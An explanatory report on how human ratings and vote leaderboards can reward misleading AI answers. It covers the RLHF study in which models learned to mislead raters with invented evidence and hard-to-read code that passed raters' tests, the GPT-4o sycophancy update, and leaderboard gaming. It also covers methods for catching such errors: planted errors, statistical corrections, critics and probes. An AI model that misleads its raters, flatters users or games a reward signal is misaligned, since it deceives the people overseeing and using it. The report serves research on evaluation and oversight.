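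One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two possible answers and arguing for its choice. The researchers tried two reward models for this task, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. Another model wrote programs. There were too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded it for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. They chose this reward because people who judged programs in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests. The reward's correlation with raters' verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between raters.

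The 35 raters for the questions came from the freelance platform Upwork, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. They had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage, but passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (several thousand words), too much to read in that time. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students rated the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run it on their own tests. All the raters had passed a trial round and earned more for correct verdicts.

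| Task and source of the reward | Change in rater approval | Rater error rate, before → after training | False positive rate, before → after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

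Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, so raters approved of the trained models more often without good reason. In the first setting, they ended up wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin.

The rise in false positives is the most direct evidence that wrong answers had become more convincing. Wen and colleagues counted only questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise cannot be explained by a change in which questions it got wrong. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the setting, so a few gullible raters cannot explain it either. Raters also spent at least as long on the trained models' answers as on the earlier ones.

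After training, wrong answers to the questions had more believable evidence, some of it invented, and more consistent arguments. Wrong programs were harder to read and more often passed the few tests that raters wrote. As a result, the quick checks that raters relied on failed to catch these errors.

In another run, the researchers rewarded the models for true correctness instead. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the imperfect rewards caused the problem, and that reinforcement learning does not always make a model's errors more convincing.

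### Whether the models had the text they needed

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind these results and found that the question-answering models rarely had the information they needed to choose the correct answer, because the program cut each story off after a few hundred tokens. The researchers had GPT-4o compare the cut stories with the full ones, and it judged that about 86% to 88% of the cut versions lacked this information. The reward models received none of the story, so they could score how plausible an argument sounded but could not check it.

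In Shapira's formula, such a reward has a strong covariance with persuasiveness and almost none with correctness. Training on it should therefore make answers more persuasive without changing their accuracy, as Wen and colleagues observed. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, their models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then fixed one of the three settings, which used Chatbot Arena votes. They gave both models the full story, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original setup.

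They also ran the newer model with the cut stories. Accuracy hardly rose above chance, so most of the improvement depended on the missing text. But accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, although it had in their repeat of the original experiment, so the decline also depended on other details of the set-up.

*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original study's team. The team argues that many developers cut long texts to save computing power, and says it withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate raters who have no time to check a long source.

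The reply is partly convincing, because a rater with three minutes and a long passage is in nearly the same position as a reward model with no passage. But a developer would normally try to give both models the material they need, and the original paper presents its training as standard practice. Chandna and colleagues say the paper never mentions the missing text. An appendix table does list the models' inputs as questions and answer options, with no passage, but the main text doesn't point this out.

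The critique weakens the claim that ordinary training on ratings makes models misleading without making them more accurate, but it does not overturn the measurements showing that raters accepted more wrong answers after training. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study, so it is unknown whether the wrong answers that remained in their repaired version had also become more convincing. A model could make fewer errors overall while raters accept a larger share of the errors that remain.

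The programming result is more reliable, despite faults in the experiment. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. In the LessWrong version, the authors say they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect on programs, but nobody has yet rerun the experiment with the faults corrected.

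### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chandna and colleagues say that training on user feedback has already rewarded misleading answers in products. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw on 28 April.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believes that the user ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

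A small change in the weights of two rewards can turn a penalty for agreement into a bonus. Suppose the main reward for agreeing with a user's false belief is 0.4 lower than for correcting it, while the reward from user feedback is 0.6 higher. If the main reward has 80% of the weight, the combined reward for agreement is 0.2 lower than for a correction. If the two rewards have equal weight, it is 0.1 higher. With a base rate of 30% and β at 2, the trained model would agree 22% of the time in the first case and 34% in the second. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published its weights.

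OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the thumbs data. From this account, user feedback likely contributed to the sycophancy, but we can't tell how much. In its first statement, which a user quoted on OpenAI's forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

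Most checks before release had gone well, including automated tests of the model's behaviour and a trial in which a small group of users seemed to like the update. But the trial relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers and patterns of use. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will also do well in a trial that uses their ratings, so the trial could not reveal the bias that training had magnified.

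Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody flagged sycophancy as such. OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy. The company weighed the testers' unease against good scores and satisfied users, and released the update. The AI newsletter Interconnects estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before a release and observes that relying on qualitative judgement feels risky.

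Within two days of the full release, OpenAI could tell from early use and user feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. On Sunday night, the company changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT gives the model. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

In its account of 2 May, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a release, even when trials with users look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, might let volunteers try some models before release, and would announce even subtle updates with their known limitations. The sycophancy tests address the failure most directly, because they can measure how often a model agrees with a user who is wrong, whether or not the user likes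 the answer.

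## Public leaderboards built on users' votes

OpenAI's trial of its GPT-4o update missed the model's flattery because it relied on the same kind of user feedback as the training. Public leaderboards that rank models by users' votes have the same weakness, and they give developers a reason to train for votes. The best known is Chatbot Arena, which began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by its scores.

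The site later became LMArena, then shortened its name to Arena in January 2026. By August 2026, its text leaderboard was based on more than 7.9 million votes on 394 models, according to Mehr News' *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی*, an Iranian report on the rankings.

### From votes to ranks

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a website where visitors write any prompt and read answers from two unnamed models side by side. They vote for one answer, for a tie or for "both are bad", and only then see the models' names.

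Arena fits the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes at once. It shows closely matched pairs more often, because their order is the least certain, and then gives votes on those pairs less weight so that they do not dominate the result. It reports the scores in points, on a scale where

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap / 400))

A lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning a vote, whatever the voter's reason, and 200 points means 76%.

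The gaps at the top are now much smaller than that. In the first week of September 2026, the top ten text models were within 15 points of one another, according to 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly summary. The first would beat the tenth in about 52% of votes. Claude Fable 5 led with 1507 points (±5), ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 with 1505 (±4).

Chiang and colleagues define a model's rank as one plus the number of models whose whole margin of error lies above its own, so two leading models whose margins overlap would share first place. Even a clear lead can depend on a few votes. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, cite a finding by Huang and colleagues that removing a handful of preferences can change which model ranks first.

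### The original check against experts

To check the quality of the votes, Chiang and colleagues randomly selected 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo, both much weaker models. Berkeley graduate students, whom the paper calls experts, judged the same answers without knowing which model wrote them. The students checked facts with a search engine and took three to five minutes per battle.

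Users and experts agreed 73% to 83% of the time, which the researchers took as evidence of decent vote quality. But GPT-4-Turbo won most battles whether users or experts judged them, so the two groups would often have agreed even if their verdicts were unrelated. The last column shows an estimate of how often, based on the published win rates and the assumption that judges always picked a winner.

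| GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | Raters compared | Agreement | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | Users and expert 1 | 72.8% | 75% |
| Llama-2-13B | Users and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73% |
| Llama-2-13B | The two experts | 89.8% | 79% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Users and expert 1 | 73.8% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Users and expert 2 | 83.1% | 71% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | The two experts | 79.4% | 76% |

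Users and experts clearly favoured the same model overall. The figures are much weaker evidence that a single vote matches what a fact-checker would find, because agreement was below chance in one of the four comparisons between users and experts. Experts agreed with each other more than with users, and Chiang and colleagues attribute most of that gap to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

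The check could not show how users judge two strong models on a hard question. It included no pair of closely matched models and did not separate easy prompts from hard ones. Its fact-checkers had only minutes for each battle and did not necessarily know the subject. Easy prompts may also make it hard to tell which model is stronger. In a separate test with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, GPT-4 beat a larger Llama 2 model on 96.7% of prompts about programming games in Python, but on only 53.3% of prompts about films.

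Careless votes damage a ranking less than these agreement rates might suggest. If voters chose at random in a fifth of all battles, a true lead of 100 points would shrink to 79, but the order would stay the same. This may be why users' votes put GPT-4-Turbo's lead over Llama-2-13B at about 254 points, while the experts' verdicts put it at 329 and 370. A bias towards something one model does more than another is worse, because it can reverse the order.

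### Adjusting for style

Length and formatting are two such features. LMSYS, which ran the site at the time, introduced a correction for them in August 2024 with *Does style matter?*. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang describe how it works in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*.

1. For each battle, they measure the difference in length between the two answers and divide it by the combined length. An answer of 40 tokens against one of 20 gets 0.33, while 520 against 500 gets only 0.02. They also compare the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists.
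2. They add these differences to the Bradley-Terry regression, each with its own weight. With length alone, the formula becomes P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + γz)), where z is the length difference and γ its weight.
3. They estimate the models' scores and the weights together. This is possible because the same model writes answers of different lengths. If models tend to win more often in the battles where their answer is the longer one, γ is positive.
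4. They rank the models by a and b alone, which amounts to comparing them at equal length and formatting.

Suppose model A usually writes 600 tokens and model B writes 200, so z is 0.5, and A wins 60% of their battles. A's log-odds of winning are 0.405. If γ is 0.5 (an invented value), length accounts for 0.25 of this, leaving 0.155. At equal length, A would win 54% of the time, and its lead would fall from 70 points to 27.

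In the real votes, length mattered most and formatting mattered much less. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied with the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o for first place, and Llama-3.1-405B rose to third.

### What the adjustment leaves in

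The adjustment for style may also remove some of the effect of quality. An answer that explains its reasoning is longer and better, and the regression can attribute part of that improvement to length. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and say they would like to run randomised trials.

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added two more features: the number of emojis and a five-step scale of tone from very negative to very positive. But a cheerful answer isn't necessarily assertive, and neither correction measures how certain an answer sounds, so a confident falsehood of ordinary length and tone still gets full credit for its votes.

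Agreement with the user is even harder to adjust for because someone first has to find the prompts where the user is wrong, as with a penalty in training. Arena scores therefore still reflect voters' preference for agreeable answers, except where it coincides with length or a positive tone.

### The two versions of Llama 4

In April 2025, Meta entered the leaderboard with a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that differed from the one it released to the public. In a statement that Willison reproduced, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the ranked version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the battles for people to inspect, added the released version to the leaderboard and changed its policies.

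Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on a podcast a few weeks later that it had been relatively easy for his team to tune a version that could rank near the top (quoted by Willison). The released model had no such tuning and ranked lower.

The case shows that a developer can raise a model's rank by training for votes, and that the rank may not apply to the model people can use. It doesn't show that the tuned version was less accurate. To find that out, someone would have to test both versions on the same questions with reference labels.

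### Private testing and the operator's reply

Singh and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, criticised the leaderboard's rules more broadly. They found that a handful of providers could test many variants in private and publish only the best score, and that one provider had tested 27. In a passage quoted in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), they also report that the site showed closed models more often than open ones and removed fewer of them, which gave the developers of closed models more voting data.

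Picking the best of many scores can raise a model's rank through luck or through real differences between the variants. With 3,000 votes, a model's score has a standard error of roughly 6 points, so the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 13 points too high by luck. New votes on the published model would remove this error. If the variants really differ, the developer gets a lasting gain by finding the one that wins the most votes.

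Arena replied that the effect of luck was small, about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it fell to zero as new votes came in. The rough calculation above gives about 14 points for 50 variants, so Arena's estimate is plausible. Arena also objected to the claim that private testing could add more than 100 points, because that figure came from a simulation in which the critics had chosen the spread between scores. The best of ten draws lies about 1.5 standard deviations above average, so a gain of 100 points requires a standard deviation of about 65, which is more than voting noise alone produces.

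Arena also said that open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard, and that the critics had arrived at 8.8% by leaving out models such as Llama and Gemma. The critics' reported gain of 112% from training on Arena data was measured on 500 fixed prompts scored by an AI judge, not by human votes. Arena's testing policy had been public since March 2024, and any provider could submit variants as long as there was capacity. Arena did confirm that it shows the best models more often, to improve the experience for users, and that large laboratories submit more variants because they develop more models.

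Arena has the better argument about luck, but its reply is less convincing for variants that really differ. It says that any sizeable boost must come from "substantial model improvements", yet votes can show only that a model has become better at winning votes. Llama 4 is the obvious reason to distinguish winning more votes from being a substantially better model.

Arena promised to mark retired models and to label scores "provisional" when a provider had tested more than ten models in parallel. The label would stay until 2,000 new votes had arrived after release. Both sides had an interest in the dispute. Singh's team included researchers from Cohere Labs, and Cohere enters its own models on the leaderboard. Arena now sells evaluations, and Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that its paid service had reached 100 million dollars in annualised revenue by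 June 2026.

### Rankings on expert prompts

In November 2025 the site launched Arena Expert, a ranking based only on the hardest prompts from expert users. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares it with the general ranking for 139 models, with both rankings adjusted for style. On general prompts, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 were nearly tied, at 1460 and 1465 points. On expert prompts, Claude had 1545 points and Grok had 1440, a gap that means Claude would win about 65% of votes between the two.

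Models that reason before they answer typically scored 15 points higher on expert prompts than on general ones, while the others scored 9 points lower. Versions of GPT-4o scored 29 to 39 points lower. Both the voters and the questions changed, so these results don't establish that experts are less easily won over by a charming manner. Older models may also fail more often on hard problems. To separate the two explanations, experts and ordinary users would have to judge the same answers.

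An expert ranking is also based on preference. People who ask a hard question in their own field are more likely to notice a bad answer, but nobody checks their votes against reference labels.

Scale AI runs a rival vote leaderboard that also draws on working people. Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, analysed over 100,000 of its battles and found that a voter's profession, not just the topic, strongly shapes which models they prefer. A model's overall rank therefore depends partly on who votes. Chiang and colleagues expected the voters on their own leaderboard to be mostly hobbyists and researchers.

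### New filters and checked facts

In July 2025, Arena also began to limit how many votes it keeps on the most frequent 0.5% of prompts and improved its detection of answers that reveal which model wrote them, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. These filters stop popular test questions and brand loyalty from distorting the scores, but they don't remove sincere votes for false answers.

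Arena made a larger change in May 2026, when it began counting votes from ordinary chats. It had been turning 10% of these one-model chats into battles partway through. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* reports two new biases in these votes. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been talking to. Arena added a term for each bias to the regression, as it had for length. These corrections are easier to justify than the one for length, because neither an answer's position on the screen nor the maker of the previous model makes the answer truer.

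In July 2026 Arena acknowledged that votes may not always reflect factual accuracy, since checking claims by hand is slow, and introduced a ranking that combines votes with checked facts. Arena samples battles at random, splits the answers into single claims and keeps those that a web search could settle. AI search agents then check each claim. The result still depends on the agents' accuracy and on how much weight Arena gives to facts. The adjustment is off by default, according to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), and visitors have to switch it on.

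Arena now also ranks AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. It ranks them by signals other than votes, such as whether users download the files and how often they have to correct the agent. In October 2026 it added an index that counts failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task.

### Whether vote ranks follow test results

Comparing vote ranks with test results is most useful among the top twenty or so models. Across all 394, the two would correlate even if votes were useless for choosing among current models, because weak models from 2023 lose votes and fail tests.

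The evidence that users' votes closely match test results is weak. On Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown*, the chat version of GPT-5.2 shared first place, while the version that reasons with medium effort came 11th. Reasoning usually helps most on problems with checkable answers, so the reasoning version would probably score higher than the chat version on tests.

Arena's own leaderboards also differ by task. Mehr News reported that in August 2026 Claude Opus 5 led the ranking for building web pages, where voters can try out the result. It was not among the top four on the text leaderboard, where the older Opus 4.6 was second. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked 7th for web pages and 18th for text. These differences show how much a model's rank depends on the task, but because both leaderboards are based on votes, they don't establish which is more accurate.

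In March 2026, Arena published a test that measures whether models object to questions built on nonsensical premises. Across more than 80 models, the share of clear objections ranged from 2% to 91%. Votes can easily fail to reflect this difference, because a voter who hasn't noticed that the premise is nonsense may well prefer a model that answers as if it made sense.

### What the votes measure well

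A vote leaderboard measures well which of two models its visitors prefer on their own prompts. The prompts are new and varied, the voters don't know which models they are judging, and the scores are precise with enough votes. This is close to the right measure for a company that wants to know which chatbot its customers will like, if those customers resemble Arena's voters.

The comparisons also hold up well over time, even though voters became harder to satisfy. Chen and colleagues studied 1.26 million Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose even among votes that appeared to come from the same person, so stricter newcomers can't be the whole explanation. But in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat.

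But the ranking would be just as stable if voters consistently favoured confident answers. *Why machines will still not rule the world* goes further, concluding that such leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users on typical questions. That conclusion is too dismissive for tasks where users can see whether an answer works, such as building a web page, but fair for questions whose answers they can't check.

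## Ways to test raters and correct their ratings

For its factuality ranking, Arena checks answers after people have voted on them. Researchers can also test the raters by giving them answers known to be right or wrong and counting how many wrong ones they accept.

### Planted errors

Planted errors are wrong answers that researchers mix into ordinary rating work without telling the raters. The share that raters accept is their false positive rate. Researchers also have to include answers known to be correct, because a rater who rejects everything would otherwise look perfect.

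The easiest way to plant an error is to edit a correct answer, for example by changing a drug dose. But raters may find an edited error easier or harder to notice than one the model made itself. A better method is to have the model take a test with an answer key and keep its wrong answers, which have its usual tone, detail and arguments.

Researchers can also use planted errors to measure particular biases. To measure the effect of assertiveness, they can show some raters a false claim in confident wording and others the same claim in hesitant wording. To measure rater sycophancy, they can attach the same false answer to two prompts, one in which the user states the false belief and one in which the user only asks the question. If raters accept the answer more often in the first case, they are rewarding agreement with the user.

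Sturgeon and colleagues planted errors in the user's message instead. Their simulated users wrote a paragraph full of information that included one false statement. The researchers told the AI judge which statement was false, so it only had to check whether the assistant had corrected it. Human raters could be told this too, so that those who share the user's mistake don't overlook it.

### Correcting an approval rate

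An approval rate combines the right answers that raters accepted with the wrong ones they missed. If TPR and FPR are the raters' true and false positive rates, and correctness is the share of the model's answers that are right, then

approval = correctness × TPR + (1 − correctness) × FPR

Solving for correctness gives

correctness = (approval − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI judges, and the same arithmetic works for human raters. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction assumes a judge who does better than random guessing. If raters accept right and wrong answers equally often, their approval contains no information about correctness, and the formula divides by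 zero.

Kim and colleagues applied the formula to the results of the AI judge that looked for matching criticisms in 65,704 pairs. They had measured its error rates on 164 pairs. If the judge had called 5% of the pairs similar, the corrected share would have been 2.1%. They acknowledge that the correction assumes the judge's error rates are the same across all the pairs.

That assumption is dangerous when researchers compare models, because one model's errors may be more convincing than another's. In the example below, both models are right half the time. Wen and colleagues measured the false positive rates before and after training on judgements of similar arguments. The true positive rate is invented.

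| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 50% | 50% |
| Right answers that raters accept (TPR) | 80% | 80% |
| Wrong answers that raters accept (FPR) | 41% | 65% |
| Approval | 60.5% | 72.5% |
| Corrected with the model's own FPR | 50% | 50% |
| Corrected with model 1's FPR | 50% | 81% |

Model 2's raw approval rate is 12 points higher than model 1's. Correcting both rates with model 1's false positive rate widens the gap to 31 points, because the formula counts the extra approval of model 2's wrong answers as evidence of right ones. Correcting with the wrong error rate can therefore be worse than not correcting at all, so researchers need planted errors from every model they compare.

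Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem in real data. Two AI judges marked answers from two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to multiple-choice biology questions with an answer key. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate according to the key, but the judges' raw verdicts put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Correcting the verdicts with the same error rates for both models widened the gap to 33.0 and 21.8 points, and the confidence intervals wrongly ruled out a tie.

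The judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. The gap between their true and false positive rates (the shares of right and wrong answers they accepted) was 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma, and 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen. Fiedler recommends checking whether this gap differs between models before applying the same correction to them, but warns that a similar gap does not make this safe. One reason is that raters who accept 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones have the same gap as raters who accept 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones.

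### How many labelled answers the correction needs

A small gap between the two rates also makes the correction imprecise. For model 2, the gap is only 0.15. If researchers measured its false positive rate as 60% instead of 65%, they would get a corrected figure of 62.5%, and if they measured it as 70%, they would get 25%. They would need roughly 1,700 right and 1,700 wrong answers with known labels to estimate model 2's correctness to within about 10 points, compared with about 260 of each for model 1.

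By comparison, checking about 100 randomly chosen answers against reference labels measures a model's accuracy to within 10 points without any raters. The correction is therefore worth using only when known labels are much cheaper than new ones, such as when the questions come from an existing test.

Another method, prediction-powered inference, starts from the random sample and uses ratings to refine it:

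estimate = accuracy in the sample + λ × (approval of all answers − approval in the sample)

The weight λ is close to zero when ratings are only weakly related to correctness. Suppose that 50% of model 2's sampled answers are right, and that raters approve 68% of the sample but 72.5% of all the answers, so the sample seems slightly worse than the rest. With raters this poor, λ is about 0.19, and the estimate rises by less than one point, to just under 51%.

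According to Fiedler, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that this method uses labels more efficiently than the older correction when verdicts are yes or no. In the biology comparison, the method correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points instead of 4.8. Fiedler advises researchers with such poor judges to make weaker claims rather than choose the method that gives the result they like best.

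Sometimes ratings cannot be corrected. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI judges that monitor agents handling transactions, describes a batch in which the judge reported no failures. Without independent human labels, the true failure rate could have been anything.

Even a perfect correction fixes only a model's average score and does not show which approved answers are wrong. For model 2, 45% of the answers that raters approve are wrong, and a developer who trains on those ratings still rewards the wrong answers. To get better training data, the developer needs better individual ratings, unless they can penalise the error in the reward.

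### What to ask raters

Raters should judge correctness separately from preference, because an overall score does not show whether they noticed an error. They should also be allowed to answer "I don't know", since a rater forced to choose may choose by tone. A developer can then discard preferences for answers that raters marked as wrong. This helps when raters notice an error but reward the answer anyway because it is kind or well written, but not when they believe the error. Wen's raters judged only correctness and still accepted most of the trained models' wrong answers to questions about long passages.

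Asking raters how confident they are could reveal which verdicts are doubtful, but the pay has to reward honesty. Wen and colleagues asked raters how confident they were that an answer was correct. When the answers were programs, a verdict given with full confidence earned $9 if it was right and $1 if it was wrong. A verdict given with 75% confidence earned $4 or $2. A rater who was 70% sure would therefore have earned $6.60 on average by claiming certainty, and $3.40 by choosing 75%. The researchers wanted to discourage raters from answering "unsure", and they warn against reading the confidence figures as true probabilities.

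A quadratic rule would remove the incentive to exaggerate confidence. A rater who assigns probability q to a verdict earns $9 × (1 − (1 − q)²) if the verdict is right and $9 × (1 − q²) if it is wrong. A rater who is 70% sure then earns $7.11 on average by saying 70% and $6.30 by claiming certainty. A bonus for accuracy requires reference labels, so researchers can pay it only on planted items or answers they check later.

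Asking raters to mark each error works well for people who can recognise the errors, such as Freitag's translators. Crowd raters may do better with narrow questions, such as whether a quotation appears in the source.

### Matching the answers

Arena uses regression to try to remove the effect of length after people have voted. Researchers who control the answers can remove it beforehand by having a model rewrite both answers to the same length and tone. A person then has to check that the rewriting has not changed any claims. This method addresses raters' tendency to trust assertive, detailed answers. It would also have made some earlier results easier to interpret, such as Sharma's comparison of short denials with long false answers.

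The case for matching the style of answers before people rate them rests on experiments showing that wording and length change people's judgements, not on a trial of matched ratings. Matching can also remove accurate statements of uncertainty. If the evidence is uncertain, "this may help" is more accurate than "this helps", and rewriting both in the same confident tone would make the better answer inaccurate. The rewriter should therefore keep statements of uncertainty about specific claims and remove only general differences in style.

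### Time, sources and tests

Wen and colleagues gave raters three minutes for each question about a long passage, but set no time limit for the three to five people who supplied each question's reference label. Those people could evidently answer well enough to provide the labels, so much of the raters' error probably came from the time limit.

More time helps less when raters use it badly. The students who judged programs spent about nine minutes on each, but they relied on a few simple tests of their own. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the raters had written but only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program. The official tests, about 34 per problem on average, came from people working without a time limit. Giving raters those tests would have helped more than another ten minutes.

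For facts, the equivalent is to give raters the relevant passage from a reliable source, so they can find an error without first suspecting one. Someone still has to choose the passage, and they can't safely rely on the model's own citations, because Wen's trained models also selected misleading fragments from the text to support wrong answers.

### Choosing which ratings to train on

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest two ways to collect better preference data. One is to recruit more representative groups of raters, who may be less inclined to reward inappropriate validation. The other is to check how raters treat valid, invalid and contested claims, then adjust the weight of each kind before training. Without this step, a model trained on data in which users are nearly always right could learn that agreement itself is good.

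Giving more weight to cases where the user is wrong helps only if raters prefer the correction in those cases. On invalid moral claims, raters slightly preferred the correction in Community Alignment but not in Chatbot Arena, so giving the Chatbot Arena cases more weight would make the model more sycophantic. A developer would have to replace the Chatbot Arena votes on these claims with judgements from better-informed raters, or leave them out.

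### AI help for raters

Raters who cannot find an error themselves may recognise it when someone points it out. In a critique, a model lists possible faults in an answer. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and the rater decides between them. Khan, Hughes and colleagues argued for debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), and McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues argued for critiques in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Other researchers have had models break a task into smaller parts or write tests for a program.

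In Wen's experiment, raters saw an argument for only one answer. Debate addresses this weakness by adding an opponent, who has a reason to point out an invented quotation. The rater can then look for the quotation in the text. But one debater is defending a wrong answer, and a rater who can't check either side may choose the better speaker.

Wen and colleagues observe that most studies of AI help for raters did not test it on subtle, misleading errors. Raters need the most help with these errors. An AI critic that catches ordinary slips may miss an error that training has made convincing, especially if it was trained on the same kind of ratings.

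More recently, AI checkers helped find errors in FrontierMath, but the AI reviewers in Kim's study also reported faults that did not exist, which a hurried rater could have believed. Neither project compared raters' accuracy with and without AI help, so they do not show when that help makes raters more accurate.

Planted errors can provide that comparison if researchers measure both how often raters accept wrong answers and how often they reject right ones. Suppose that raters accept 80% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones. With a critic that objects to everything, they might accept 60% and 45%. They would accept fewer wrong answers, but only because they were more suspicious, since the gap between the rates would still be 15 points. With a better critic, they might accept 78% and 35%. The gap would then be 43 points, so the critic would have helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

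Wen and colleagues also tried to detect misleading answers without raters. They trained a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity as input. It worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs when a trigger appeared. It did little better than guessing on the models that had become misleading through training on ratings. The probe may have failed because those models did not represent their wrong answers as false, so there was no deception to detect.

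### Whether an AI judge can replace a rater

AI judges are cheap and do not get tired, but they have preferences of their own. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) compared three AI judges with human choices on 27,734 pairs of answers, excluding prompts with an objectively correct answer. The judges agreed with people about 70% of the time. On academic and legal advice from Reddit, GPT-5.1 agreed with users only about 30% of the time, which is worse than chance. It tended to prefer longer, more formal academic advice, while users tended to prefer shorter, more casual comments.

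Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a way to decide whether an AI judge can replace human raters. It needs at least three raters and 50 to 100 items, and works as follows:

1. Leave out one rater. For each item, compare how well that rater and the AI judge agree with the remaining raters.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the judge did at least as well as the rater, and the share on which the rater did at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
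3. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the rater's share minus an allowance. The allowance reflects the cost of human work, and the researchers used 0.1 for crowd raters and 0.2 for experts.
4. Repeat this for every rater, with a statistical adjustment for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

In the published experiments, on nine of ten datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. Success also varied within a dataset of skin lesion images, where every model tested passed on questions about colour but models did poorly on questions about shape.

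The test compares each rater with the same group, so it does not suit crowd work in which different people label different items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) solves this by repeatedly drawing three human labels for each item and replacing one with the AI judge's label. The judge passes if the replacement raises disagreement by no more than 10% and the result is statistically reliable. For example, if the human labels have a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44, which corresponds to an alpha of 0.56.

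AI judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each. Every judge passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but none passed on the dataset about persuasion. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because there may be little common judgement for the AI to match.

### Agreement with biased raters

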